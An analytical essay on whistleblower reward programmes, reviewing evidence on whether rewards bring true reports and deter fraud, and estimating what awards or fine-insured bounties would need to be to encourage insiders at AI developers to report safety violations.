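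In 2014 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority rejected rewards for whistleblowers. They told Parliament, in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, that they had found no evidence that payment increased the number or quality of reports. American rewards went to a small number of people, they said, and they worried that a similar system would be costly to run and could weaken reporting inside companies. They chose instead to strengthen companies' internal reporting arrangements.

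Other British authorities paid informants, but usually without promising a percentage. The competition authority offered up to £100,000 for information about cartels and raised the limit to £250,000 in 2023. HMRC, the tax authority, paid informants at its discretion.

In November 2025 HMRC introduced a scheme much closer to the American model, with rewards of 15–30% of the extra tax it collects, excluding interest and penalties. HMRC can decide not to pay. The scheme covers only tax, so it doesn't reverse the financial regulators' 2014 decision. HMRC has to investigate and collect the tax before it pays anyone, so the first large rewards could be years away.

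## Do rewards bring more true reports and less wrongdoing?

The economists Spagnolo and Nyreröd, who have reviewed the research on rewards, are more optimistic than the British financial regulators were in 2014. They call the evidence on American programmes "rather encouraging" in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*. In *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards*, they complain that even important institutions have made claims about rewards that have no empirical support or contradict the available research.

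Evidence is hard to gather because nobody can count hidden violations. If reports double after a government introduces rewards, employees may have become more willing to report, or wrongdoing may have increased. The best studies therefore compare industries, courts or companies where informants could expect different rewards.

### Employees in health care

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and excluded those that looked weak or involved small or foreign companies. For each remaining case, they read about 800 news articles to identify who first revealed the fraud.

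Employees revealed 17% of the frauds that companies didn't disclose themselves, more than any other group. Auditors revealed 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and whistleblowers can often use the False Claims Act, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

Dyck and colleagues found that this gap remained when they tested two explanations other than money, namely that employees in regulated industries are more sensitive to misconduct, and that health-care companies have fewer layers of management between ordinary staff and the executives who commit fraud. They also found that a smaller share of the lawsuits against health-care companies were frivolous, meaning that a court dismissed them or the company settled for less than $3 million. This is only indirect evidence about the quality of whistleblowers' reports,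 because shareholders filed these lawsuits.

The study's main weakness is its small sample. Employees revealed only 27 of the frauds, and the percentages imply that about seven of those were in health care. If employees had revealed five health-care frauds instead of seven, their share of health-care cases would have been about 29%. Health-care fraud may also be easier for ordinary staff to notice, since it often involves false bills that many people handle.

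The same study offers some evidence on protection without rewards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection against dismissal and required public companies to set up confidential channels for complaints about accounting, but it didn't offer payment. The share of frauds revealed by employees then fell from 18% to 13%. Auditors became much more active at the same time, which reduced everyone else's share, so the fall doesn't show that employees became less willing to report. But there is no sign that protection alone brought more employees forward. Dyck and colleagues suggest that keeping a job is a small benefit to someone whose coworkers shun her, and no benefit if the company goes bankrupt.

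### Courts that became more generous

A more convincing test holds the law constant and changes the expected reward. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined 5,138 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed under the False Claims Act from 1994 to 2012. Federal district courts must follow the appeals court for their region, and decisions by three appeals courts increased what a whistleblower could expect to receive. A 1994 decision limited the government's control over settlements in cases it hadn't joined. A 2002 decision allowed damages to exceed the amount in the original complaint, and a 2007 decision allowed penalties far larger than the damages.

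Dey and colleagues compared the change in the affected districts with the change elsewhere over the same period, which would remove the effect of a national scandal that led to more lawsuits everywhere. They found that the affected courts received 6.9% more lawsuits. The average district court received 2.88 a year, so this is about one extra lawsuit per court every five years.

The extra lawsuits don't seem to have been weaker than the others. The Department of Justice spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case. Dey and colleagues take this as a sign of better information, since the department can dismiss a poor claim quickly. The share of lawsuits that the department joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3%. Both should have fallen if the extra lawsuits had come mainly from people who were driven by greed and had nothing useful to report.

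The department might have caused these results by working harder in the affected districts, since higher recoveries also benefit the government. Dey and colleagues checked this by looking at cases that the department had brought without a whistleblower, and found much smaller effects. They also found no fall in lawsuits elsewhere, which suggests that whistleblowers weren't just moving their cases to more generous courts. But everyone in the study could already claim a share of the recovery, so the results show the effect of increasing an existing reward, which may differ from the effect of introducing one.

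A reward programme can still attract many claims that fail. Of the lawsuits for which Dey and colleagues obtained court documents, fewer than 30% were settled. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2025) found that the number of successful health-care lawsuits had stayed at around 75 a year since 1995, while the number dismissed kept rising. Some of the dismissed claims may have been true but too expensive to prove, and some companies may have settled false claims to avoid a trial.

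An AI regulator with an online tip form should expect a lower success rate than this. A whistleblower who sues under the False Claims Act needs a lawyer and may spend years on the case, which discourages people who know their evidence is weak. A tip is so easy to send that two people sent the SEC thousands of them. The SEC's perjury declaration adds a penalty for lying but not for being wrong.

### Can payment weaken moral motives?

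A reward might discourage some people who would otherwise report a violation because they think reporting is right. Economists call this crowding out. These people may worry that colleagues will think they did it for money. They may also start to treat the decision as a financial one and conclude that the payment isn't worth the trouble.

Crowding out can occur even when a reward increases the total number of reports. Suppose 20 of the 100 employees who know about violations would report them without payment. If a reward persuades 15 of the others but puts off five of the original 20, the total rises to 30. If a much smaller reward persuades only two and still puts off five, the total falls to 17. A token payment may be worse than none, because it can make reporting look mercenary without being large enough to persuade employees who fear for their careers.

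One laboratory experiment tested how rewards and the prospect of social approval or disapproval affected reporting when a firm broke the law at the public's expense. Rewards made participants significantly more likely to report, and didn't substantially weaken the motives that came from caring what others would think. The prospect of social judgement increased reporting when the public knew about the harm, but reduced it when the public didn't.

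Dey and colleagues mention two earlier studies that suggest the same thing. One found that internal auditors were more likely to report wrongdoing if their employer offered an incentive, and the other found something similar among business students.

Other experiments have found that payment does weaken moral motives, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. Differences in design could account for much of the disagreement. This crowding out should be stronger when the payment is small, when other people can see it, and when many participants already want to report for moral reasons. If an experiment recruits mostly selfish participants, they have little moral motivation for payment to weaken. Participants are also usually paid soon afterwards and don't risk their careers, whereas a real informant may wait years for an uncertain award. Laboratory results are therefore better evidence of how motives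 interact than of how many employees a real programme would persuade to report.

Interviews with people who had money at stake suggest that moral and financial motives can coexist. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim and colleagues, 2010) reports interviews with people who had exposed major health-care fraud through the False Claims Act. They included 22 employees, according to Taxpayers Against Fraud's *Importance of Whistleblowers to Reducing Fraud* (2012). The interviewees' main motives were moral, and few had set out to file a lawsuit. Many sued only after seeing how their company responded to an internal complaint.

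According to Bankhead (2010), the researchers acknowledged that they included only successful cases against pharmaceutical companies, and that the informants may have misremembered their reasons or given the ones that sounded best. The interviews also couldn't include anyone the prospect of a reward had put off, because those people never sued.

The risk of crowding out seems real but manageable. In the courts that became more generous, the extra money encouraged more whistleblowers than it discouraged. For AI, the finding about social judgement may matter more than the one about money. The public can't see the harm that a badly tested model might do, so an engineer who reports such a model may expect blame from her colleagues and no gratitude from anyone else. A regulator could reduce this problem by keeping her identity and award confidential and by publicly explaining, once the case is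 over, what danger her report exposed.

### Do rewards draw people away from internal reporting?

Companies often object that rewards encourage employees to go straight to the government. The law firm Akin Gump argues in *Preventing Government Overpayments to Qui Tam Plaintiffs* that the False Claims Act undermines companies' compliance programmes because employees can ignore internal reporting rules and sue. It proposes capping awards at 10% for anyone who sues without first using the company's internal system.

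The objection is worth taking seriously in AI, where an internal report might get a faulty test repeated within days. A regulator would probably need much longer to understand the problem and order the company to fix it. If rewards persuaded engineers to bypass their safety team, mistakes that managers would have been glad to hear about could take longer to fix.

The best available data don't show that rewards discourage employees from reporting internally first. Dey and colleagues read the court documents of 1,666 employee whistleblowers and found that 897 had reported inside the company first, although the law didn't require them to. When the expected rewards increased, the share of lawsuits that followed an internal report didn't fall significantly. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3, so a large fall is unlikely. Kesselheim and colleagues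 also found that nearly all the insiders they interviewed had tried to fix the problem internally.

Direct reports weren't less credible either. About 30% of the lawsuits from employees who went straight to the authorities ended in a settlement, compared with about 25% of those that followed an internal report, and the average settlement was about the same. Most employees who went straight to the authorities didn't say why. Those who did most often cited fear of retaliation.

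However, this evidence has a gap that matters for AI. Dey and colleagues only saw complaints that ended in a lawsuit. They couldn't count the problems that employees reported internally and companies fixed, so they couldn't tell whether the total number of internal reports had changed. They also couldn't tell whether employees had given their companies enough time to respond. Someone who told her manager on Monday and sued on Friday would still count as having reported internally.

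The same gap makes it hard to judge how companies treat internal reports. The whistleblowers said their companies had ignored the problem in 60% of cases, tried to cover it up in 10% and opened an investigation in only 6%. These are one side's accounts of disputes that ended in court, and companies that investigated promptly and corrected the problem would rarely appear in the data.

Akin Gump's proposal would reduce the incentive to skip internal reporting, but it would also penalise an engineer whose managers had ordered the violation. The SEC's 120-day rule is a better compromise, because it lets an employee report internally without losing her place to someone who contacts the agency first. Developers could also pay for useful internal reports, and the study of internal auditors suggests that incentives from an employer can work. A company would have little reason to pay for news it wanted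 to suppress, so these payments could supplement a public reward but not replace it.

Legislators shouldn't expect too much from hotlines. In Dey and colleagues' sample, employees who reported internally usually told their direct supervisor or top management, and only 2–4% used a hotline. The sample may miss reports to hotlines that worked so well that no lawsuit followed, but other hotlines had wrong telephone numbers or broken websites. An AI developer that sets up an anonymous channel to comply with SB 53 will still receive many warnings through ordinary conversations, so its managers need to know how to handle them.

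### What informants add to an investigation

Rewards that bring in more informants help only if the informants tell investigators something new. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared US cases of false financial reporting with and without whistleblowers. Cases with whistleblowers led to higher penalties for companies and employees and longer prison sentences for guilty executives. Regulators also began proceedings sooner in these cases.

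An earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2015), covered 1,133 companies that faced enforcement between 1978 and 2012, and 145 of them had drawn at least one whistleblower complaint, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck. Compliance Week reported that whistleblowers' help had increased penalties by 30% and nearly doubled prison sentences.

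The earlier version also found that whistleblowers lengthened investigation and enforcement by ten months on average, JD Supra reported, perhaps because investigators had more information to check. This can be consistent with the later finding, since a case may start sooner and still take longer to finish. In accounting fraud, a stronger case may justify the extra ten months. An AI regulator deciding whether to stop the release of a dangerous model couldn't wait that long, so it would need the power to act before proving a violation.

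Call and colleagues adjusted for differences such as the number and type of violations, but whistleblowers may still have been more likely to report the worst frauds, which would have led to heavy penalties anyway. Most of the cases also date from before the SEC's current reward programme. The study therefore supports the claim that informants are valuable, but it can't show that people who come forward for a reward are as valuable as those who did so without one.

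### Medicare spending after whistleblower lawsuits

Rewards could do more good by preventing violations than by helping to punish them. Leder-Luis estimated this deterrent effect for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, using the four largest groups of whistleblower lawsuits with suitable data. These lawsuits led to $1.9 billion in settlements.

Leder-Luis had to estimate what Medicare would have spent if nobody had sued. The study built an artificial comparison group, which economists call a synthetic control, by combining other kinds of Medicare spending that had grown in a similar way, sometimes in different years, and that whistleblowers had not yet challenged. The estimated saving is the gap between this group's spending and actual spending in the five years after the first lawsuit. Where doctors replaced one treatment with another, the estimate includes the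 cost of the replacement.

| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Estimated saving over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating costs to claim extra payments for expensive patients | $923 million | $17.46 billion |
| Admitting patients to hospital unnecessarily | $172 million | $1.22 billion |
| Keeping patients in hospital for a spinal procedure that didn't require it | $214 million | $281 million |
| Promoting Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | –$42 million |

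The total saving was almost $19 billion, about ten times the settlements, but the first case accounts for 92% of that saving. Without it, the saving is $1.46 billion, roughly 1.5 times the settlements of about $987 million. The next whistleblower lawsuit would therefore probably save less than ten times its settlement.

The estimate for the first case is also uncertain, because it assumes that payments for expensive patients, which had been rising quickly, would have kept rising. When Leder-Luis made the more cautious assumption that spending in all four cases would have stayed at its level from the year before the lawsuits, the total saving was $5.56 billion, still almost three times the settlements. However, Medicare stopped using the manipulated formula in 2004, so part of the fall in payments for expensive patients may reflect a change in the rules. The hospital chain at the centre of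 the first case was also receiving bad press when the whistleblower sued.

The Botox result shows that a lawsuit can succeed without preventing anything. About two months after the manufacturer settled, the Food and Drug Administration approved Botox for migraines, a use that had been part of the dispute. Spending ended up slightly higher than in the comparison group.

Leder-Luis estimates that the federal government spent less than $108.5 million in 2018 on health-care lawsuits from whistleblowers, so even a modest saving could justify the cost. But the study measures the effects of the lawsuits, some of which might have happened without rewards. If investigators would otherwise have found the same frauds a year later, the rewards produced only one year of savings.

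Leder-Luis also checked whether the fear of lawsuits discouraged useful treatment. After the lawsuits over the spinal procedure, patients whom a statistical model predicted it would harm were 7% less likely to receive it, and those it was predicted to help were 7% more likely. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one procedure.

Leder-Luis published these findings in September 2025, and they are the most recent of the main results on rewards, but the Medicare data end in 2016. The lawsuits that Dey and colleagues studied end in 2012, and the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied end in 2004, so none of this research can show how informants respond to the very large awards of recent years.

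### Accounting fraud after the Dodd-Frank Act

The SEC's reward programme is harder to evaluate because it began to apply to almost every public company in 2011. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used state laws to form a comparison group. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had their own False Claims Acts that could cover financial fraud. If the pension fund of one of these states owned shares in a company, someone who exposed accounting fraud at the company could claim a reward from the state. Managers of these companies already had reason to fear paid informants, so the federal programme should have changed their behaviour less than that of other managers.

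Accounting fraud became 12–22% less likely at the newly exposed companies, relative to those that state laws already covered. Berger and Lee use an estimate that about 11.2% of large public companies are committing fraud at any time. A 17% fall, the middle of their range, would reduce this to about 9.3%, meaning the programme would prevent fraud at roughly one large company in 50.

Dodd-Frank introduced both rewards and protection from retaliation, so either could have caused the fall. The state laws help to separate their effects. Berger and Lee found that exposure to a state law reduced the probability of fraud by 11.5%, and that the effect was stronger where whistleblowers had stronger financial incentives. One would expect this pattern if managers feared that money would persuade someone to report fraud.

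Nobody can observe hidden fraud directly, so Berger and Lee used the F-score, a statistical estimate of how likely a company is to have manipulated its accounts. If managers learned to manipulate accounts in ways the score doesn't detect, they would seem to have become honest. Wiedman and Zhu (2023), in *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program*, also found significantly less fraud in financial reporting after the programme began, which makes Berger and Lee's result more credible. Berger and Lee found no effect on what companies paid their auditors, but they didn't estimate the programme's other costs.

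### Which findings could apply to AI?

The findings on reporting are the most likely to apply to AI. Dyck and colleagues argue that employees are good at exposing fraud because they learn about it in their normal work, while outsiders have to search for it. An engineer who sees a falsified test log also learns about it through her work. Like whistleblowers in health care, she would have to weigh a possible award against the risk to her career. It is therefore reasonable to expect larger rewards to bring more reports from employees of AI developers, but there is no good basis for predicting how many more.

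Late reports are less useful in AI than in fraud. At least 80% of the cases in Beri and Baker's dataset involved continuing wrongdoing, and where the end date was known, it had typically lasted about three years. A tip in the second year of a false medical billing scheme can still prevent the third year's false bills. If a company releases a model that helps someone carry out a devastating attack, a tip the day after the attack may help punish the company but can't undo the attack. An award set as a percentage of the fine might even encourage an informant to wait while the violation and the likely fine grew. The SEC can reduce awards for unreasonable delay, and an AI regulator would have even more reason to do so.

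The figures on prevention shouldn't be applied to AI. Leder-Luis could measure fraud in monthly payments, and Berger and Lee could compare many public companies, but there are only a few frontier developers, and the disasters that legislators most want to prevent may never have happened. If ten developers broke a rule as often as large companies commit fraud, about 1.1 of them would be breaking it at any time. A 17% reduction would lower this to 0.9. No study could reliably distinguish that change from chance, even if the reduction prevented a catastrophe.

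Rewards could still deter violations for the same reason they deter fraud, as long as the fines are large. Suppose a reward programme raises the chance of detection from 20% to 40%. If the fine is $1 million, the expected cost of a violation rises by only $200,000, which a frontier developer could ignore. If the fine is $1 billion, the expected cost rises by $200 million. A small fine would also attract few informants, even if they received a generous percentage of it.

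Fear of informants could also discourage companies from testing their models for dangers, an effect that studies of billing and accounting would be unlikely to detect. A company has to issue bills and publish accounts, but it can often choose whether to investigate a possible danger. If the law punishes companies for concealing dangerous test results, a manager who expects her staff to report such results may prefer not to run the test. Legislators can reduce this risk by requiring the tests and records, so that employees can also claim an award for reporting missing ones.

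## How large must a reward be, and who should pay it?

An engineer who thinks about reporting her employer has to weigh an uncertain payment against a loss that is much more likely. Iwasaki (2018), in *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting*, states the choice in its simplest form: an employee goes to the authorities if her personal cost is no greater than the reward she expects. If the reward is a share of the fine, and she also cares about doing the right thing, reporting pays when

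p × s × F + M ≥ C

In this condition, p is the chance that her report leads to an award, F is the sanction the authority collects, and s is her share of it. M is the monetary value she places on acting on her conscience. C is the loss she expects from retaliation, legal costs and a damaged career.

### A worked illustration

Pay gives a rough idea of C. Staff at frontier AI companies often earn "medium-to-high six figures", according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*. That suggests about $500,000 to $900,000 a year. If an engineer expected to lose three years' pay, C would be $1.5 million to $2.7 million. For a senior researcher on an assumed $1.5 million a year, the same three-year loss would make C $4.5 million.

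Suppose the chance of an award is 10%, the share is 30% (the most the SEC pays), and M is zero. The engineer at the lower end of the pay range would need a sanction of $1.5 million ÷ (0.1 × 0.3), or $50 million. The senior researcher would need $150 million. These are illustrations, and the result depends heavily on p:

| Chance of an award | Sanction needed if C is $1.5 million | If C is $2.7 million | If C is $4.5 million |
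|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500 million | $900 million | $1.5 billion |
| 10% | $50 million | $90 million | $150 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $18 million | $30 million |

An insider with documents should have a far better chance of an award than the average tipster, because many tips contain no useful evidence. The SEC's recent average is about one award recipient for every 310 tips, which would put p below the first row. Her chances also depend on the agency. *Why Whistleblowing Works* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) argues that no rational whistleblower would report to an agency that can't or won't investigate properly. In the illustration, hiring enough investigators to raise p from 10% to 20% would help the informant as much as doubling every fine.

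Assuming three years' lost pay may be too pessimistic, because Beri and Baker found career damage in about half of their cases. A 50% chance of losing three years' pay would halve both C and the sanction needed. Delay raises the sanction needed. If the engineer discounts future money at 7% a year, an award that arrives in five years is worth about 71% of its face value to her, so the $50 million sanction would have to be $70 million.

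M is the hardest term to estimate. If acting on her conscience were worth $500,000 to the engineer, the sanction needed would fall from $50 million to about $33 million. At $1.5 million, she would report without any award. Most of the whistleblowers that Beri and Baker studied had moral motives, so an M of zero would be unusual among known whistleblowers. It may be more common among the colleagues who stayed silent, whom a reward is supposed to persuade.

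The condition also shows why protecting whistleblowers is good value. If p is 10% and s is 30%, cutting the engineer's expected loss by $100,000 has the same effect as raising the sanction by $3.3 million.

American experience is consistent with the idea that small rewards achieve little. *Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati, 2018) describes an earlier SEC programme that rewarded only tips about insider trading and paid a total of $159,537 to five people in more than 20 years. The IRS used to pay informants about 5% of what it collected with their help, and the share rose to about 20% after the reform of 2006. Over the same period, annual collections from informants' tips rose from around $100 million to $400–500 million. The reform also created a dedicated office and made awards mandatory, so the larger share may not explain the whole increase.

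### What fines under AI laws could pay

If legislators added whistleblower awards to the main AI safety laws, most American fines would be too small to fund them. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation by a large developer (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

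The EU's AI Act is much stricter. The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table shows what an informant would receive under each law if her reward were 30% of the maximum fine.

| Law | Maximum fine | Award at 30% | Expected value at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $300,000 | $30,000 |
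| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $900,000 | $90,000 |
| EU AI Act, turnover of €500 million or less | €15 million | €4.5 million | €450,000 |
| EU AI Act, turnover of €10 billion | €300 million | €90 million | €9 million |

Only the reward in the last row would cover the engineer's expected loss, and only if the EU fined the company close to the maximum. A fine of a tenth of the maximum would reduce the reward's expected value to €900,000.

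The SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million, so a single maximum fine under SB 53, which is exactly $1 million, would not qualify under the same rule. Two maximum fines in one case would, because the SEC's threshold applies to the total sanctions in an action, as National Law Review's *Whistleblower Rewards for Reporting Wrongdoing* explains. But it would take 50 maximum fines to reach the $50 million in the illustration. To add awards to SB 53, California would have to drop the threshold, raise the fines, or fund the awards from another source.

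### Why small violations can need large rewards

According to Givati, the smallest reward that would deter a violation depends on the violator's gain, what the informant personally stands to lose by reporting, and the chance that her report succeeds.

The reward needed depends on how the developer's gain from a violation compares with the fine. Suppose a developer would earn $20 million by skipping a required test. If the fine is $100 million, the violation stops being profitable when the chance of paying it reaches 20%. If the fine is $40 million, the chance has to reach 50%. To raise it that far, the government must persuade more employees to report, including those with more to lose, so it has to offer a larger reward. Givati concludes that minor violations may need larger rewards than serious ones, because legislators often set lower fines for minor violations.

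With a fine of $1 million, no reward could deter this developer, because the company would be $19 million better off even if an employee was certain to report the violation. SB 53's fines apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of the violator's revenue. Prosecutors could add fines for related violations, and bad publicity might cost the company more than the fine, but neither would make the engineer's award large enough.

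Personal cost also differs between informants. Givati suggests that a young employee at a start-up may need a higher reward than someone about to retire from a car manufacturer, because the younger person has more future earnings to lose. Many AI engineers are closer to the start-up employee. The rules that guide SEC and IRS awards include neither personal cost nor the other two factors in Givati's model.

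*A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) finds that the best reward can rise or fall as informants stand to lose more by reporting. One plausible reason is that informants with a lot to lose are expensive to persuade, so a government may do better to spend the money on investigators. For AI, this would favour rewards for violations that only insiders could know about, and inspections for those that outsiders could find cheaply.

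### Why rewards need an upper limit

Arithmetic supports Beri and Baker's advice to keep awards below the full sanction. If an informant and a company conspire, together they pay the fine F and get back a share s of it, so the violation costs them (1 − s)F. With a fine of $50 million and a share of 30%, they lose $35 million. With a share of 100%, they lose nothing and keep whatever the violation earned. If the award were larger than the fine, they would make money even from a violation that earned nothing. The fine deters them only if (1 − s)F exceeds the gain from the violation.

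This limit can be lower than the award an informant needs. At a 10% chance of success, the engineer with $1.5 million to lose needs an award of $15 million. An award that large would avoid encouraging collusion only if the fine were even larger, so under SB 53 no percentage of the fine could be both large enough for her and small enough to prevent collusion. The state would have to raise the fine, improve her chances or reduce what she stands to lose.

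Large awards may also discourage employees from reporting crimes internally. In Iwasaki's model, an employee who dislikes the harm from a crime can report it inside the company, but if her report prevents the crime, she loses the chance of an award. As the award grows from zero, internal reports first become more common, because managers know that the employee might go to the authorities if they ignore her. Beyond a certain point, internal reports become rarer, because she would be giving up too much money.

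In Iwasaki's numerical example, internal reporting peaks at 21% of employees, when the expected reward is 10 units. A reward of 13 is best for society, because the extra deterrence from outside reports outweighs the loss of internal reports. The numbers are invented, so they can't be used to set the right percentage for AI, but the example shows that a reward isn't necessarily too high just because it reduces internal reporting somewhat. Dey and colleagues studied court records and found no significant fall in internal reporting when expected rewards rose, so American awards may not yet be large enough to discourage it.

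Two other models describe harms that would not appear in those court records. Zheng and Nan, whose work is described in the McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, consider a manager who discovers a defect and must decide whether to tell a worker who could fix it. If the reward for reporting is too high, the manager may keep quiet, and the defect remains. De Mot and Mungan (2024), in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, argue that employers may choose recruits partly because they are unlikely to report them, rather than for their ability. An AI developer that did this might avoid hiring the researchers who care most about safety. A high reward also makes false accusations more tempting, and *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* recommends combining larger rewards with tougher penalties for fraudulent reports.

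These results are theoretical, and none shows how large the effects would be at an AI developer. They add to Beri and Baker's case for introducing large awards gradually, but they don't justify an award too small to persuade anyone to report.

### When the violator cannot pay

A percentage award is no use to an informant if the violator has no money, such as a chip smuggler's empty shell company. Iwasaki notes that when violators have limited wealth, the expected penalty can also be smaller than their gain from the crime. A start-up with little to lose may take risks that an established company would avoid, and its staff would have less reason to report those risks.

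Legislators could instead promise a fixed sum. An informant would know in advance what she could earn, and she could receive it even if her report stopped a dangerous release before anyone had broken a rule. But the right amount is hard to choose. Under one US bank-fraud law, an informant can receive at most $1.6 million, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Emergency Deadline (June 1, 2026)*. With a 10% chance of receiving it, that award would be worth $160,000 to the engineer, about a ninth of her expected loss. A fixed award of $15 million would cover her expected loss, but if the fine were only $1 million, a company and an employee could stage a violation and make $14 million between them.

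Someone also has to fund a fixed award. Until 1996, the IRS paid informants from money appropriated by Congress, which then switched the source to the proceeds collected from the taxpayer who was reported. An AI regulator could use taxes or charge every large developer a fee. Two $15 million awards a year would cost $30 million, which a few frontier developers could easily afford between them. A fee would make companies that follow the rules pay for those that don't, but the compliant companies would also benefit if the scheme prevented a disaster that would have led to much harsher regulation. Political support is a bigger problem, because officials may hesitate to give an engineer $15 million when no violator has paid for it.

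Compensation for lost equity would be cheaper, because it only replaces what the informant has lost. The engineer on $500,000 a year might receive half of her pay in shares, roughly the proportion in self-reported figures from Anthropic. Replacing three years of those shares would then reduce her expected loss by $750,000 and the sanction needed from $50 million to $25 million. California's current penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per employee for each violation, about a week of her pay.

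A fund could pay this compensation soon after a dismissal and recover the money from the employer later. The compensation would give an informant little to split with a dishonest employer, since she would end up no richer than if she had kept her job. But shares in a private company are difficult to value, and compensation alone would not persuade someone who has no moral reason to report. Prompt compensation is still more realistic than a percentage award under current state laws, where fines are small. A percentage award could supplement it where fines are large, as in the EU.

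### How fine-insured bounties work

A more radical way to deal with violators who can't pay is to make them buy insurance before they do anything risky. The economist Robin Hanson's *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, published on Overcoming Bias, proposes this for criminal law in general. It would also let many competing bounty hunters collect evidence against anyone, including each other, to break the "blue wall of silence" that protects corrupt police.

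Hanson proposes requiring everyone to carry insurance for at least a few million dollars of legal liability. Courts would punish almost every crime with a fine, which the insurer would pay. Whoever gathers the evidence and proves the case in court would receive a bounty. Insurers and their clients could agree on monitoring, restrictions or extra punishments in return for lower premiums. Only people who fail to buy insurance would need an official punishment other than a fine.

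Overcoming Bias' *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* proposes a fine equal to the harm from the crime divided by the chance of catching the criminal, plus the costs of enforcement. If a crime does $1 million of harm and courts convict one offender in five, the fine should be at least $5 million. Offenders then pay, on average, an amount equal to the harm. The bounty can be smaller than the fine, and Overcoming Bias' *Expand Bounty Hunting* suggests raising it gradually, so that easy cases cost little and hard ones still attract hunters.

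The Extinction Bounties project applies the idea to AI that could cause human extinction. In its version the whole fine goes to the person who proves the violation. A scheme of this kind could work as follows:

1. Legislators ban an activity, such as developing new frontier models, and set a fine of $1 million per person.
2. AI researchers and companies whose work might break the ban buy insurance that would pay the fine.
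3. The insurer examines each applicant, sets a premium and may insist on monitoring.
4. An informant or professional bounty hunter collects evidence of a violation and proves it in court.
5. The insurer pays the $1 million, and the person who proved the case receives it.
6. The insurer raises the offender's premium or refuses to renew the policy.

A bounty of $1 million would not satisfy the engineer's condition, because a 10% chance of it is worth only $100,000. But she could collect a bounty for each person she reported. *Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent* describes a hypothetical in which Arkansas fines people $1,000 for working to advance AI and pays the money to whoever reports them. Each additional coworker increases both the number of people who might report the group and the reward for doing so. If each fine were $1 million, an engineer who proved a case against 100 colleagues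 would receive $100 million, and a 10% chance of that is worth $10 million. A large project would therefore be very hard to keep secret.

The insurer is supposed to prevent many violations before an informant is needed. If it thinks a client has a 5% chance of a $1 million fine in a year, its expected payout is $50,000. If monitoring reduces the chance to 0.5%, the expected payout falls to $5,000, so client and insurer can both save money by agreeing to monitoring. Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* predicts that insurers will hire experts, demand activity logs and reject applicants who look dangerous. Clients with nothing to hide could get lower premiums by sharing their records, leaving suspicious applicants with higher ones.

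*The Forward* cites aviation, where underwriters often refuse to cover airlines that don't meet strict maintenance and training standards. It credits pressure from insurers with helping to bring about flight recorders and weather radar. This supports the idea that insurers can improve safety, but aviation insurers have decades of accidents to learn from, and an insurer pricing the risk of an uncontrollable AI would have no similar record. The risk of a fine for an undeclared training run would be easier to price, since it would depend mainly on the client's conduct and the chance of detection.

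A national scheme could also drive AI projects abroad. Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* describes three ways to prevent this. The best would be a treaty that defined the banned activities. If governments couldn't agree, a smaller coalition, perhaps including the United States, the EU, Japan and South Korea, could adopt matching laws. Failing that, the United States could act alone by fining violators who did business with Americans, much as it already enforces its laws on foreign bribery and sanctions.

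American courts might be able to enforce a fine against a foreign company that has American customers or bank accounts, but they would have much more trouble with a government laboratory that has neither. The laboratory wouldn't need a private insurer, and its government could refuse to enforce the fine. *Making It Global* argues that unilateral enforcement is very unlikely to lead to armed conflict, because the rules would affect only a few thousand top researchers. But a government that considers those researchers vital to its security might object strongly, however few they are.

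### Objections to fine-insured bounties

The first danger is blackmail. Suppose the fine is $10 million and the bounty is $2 million. An informant with good evidence could offer to keep quiet for $5 million, and both she and the insurer would be better off than if she went to court. Ordinary reward programmes have the same weakness. If a company faces a $100 million fine and the informant expects a $30 million award, both could gain from a secret payment of $50 million.

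Hanson points out several obstacles to such deals. The insurer can't be sure that nobody else has the evidence. The blackmailer may be bluffing, or may be recording the conversation to use in court. She can also come back for more money, so the insurer would want to spread its payments over time. Where the fine is more than about three times the bounty, Hanson would ban these deals and most contact between hunters and insurers. But a hunter who learned that someone was planning a crime could then no longer sell the insurer a warning, and might wait for the crime and collect the bounty instead.

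Paying the informant the whole fine would reduce the temptation, since the informant would have no reason to accept less than the fine and the insurer would have no reason to pay more. But a developer could also lose its project if the violation became public, and it might pay far more than the fine to avoid that. In a fictional story in *The Forward*, an insurer obtains documents showing that a company has cut corners, and quietly avoids insuring the company's staff. After the company collapses, the insurer is rumoured to have secretly sold the evidence to the company's founder at a large profit, and the public never learns what was in the documents. The story is meant to show how well insurers would police their clients, but it also shows how they could profit by concealing violations.

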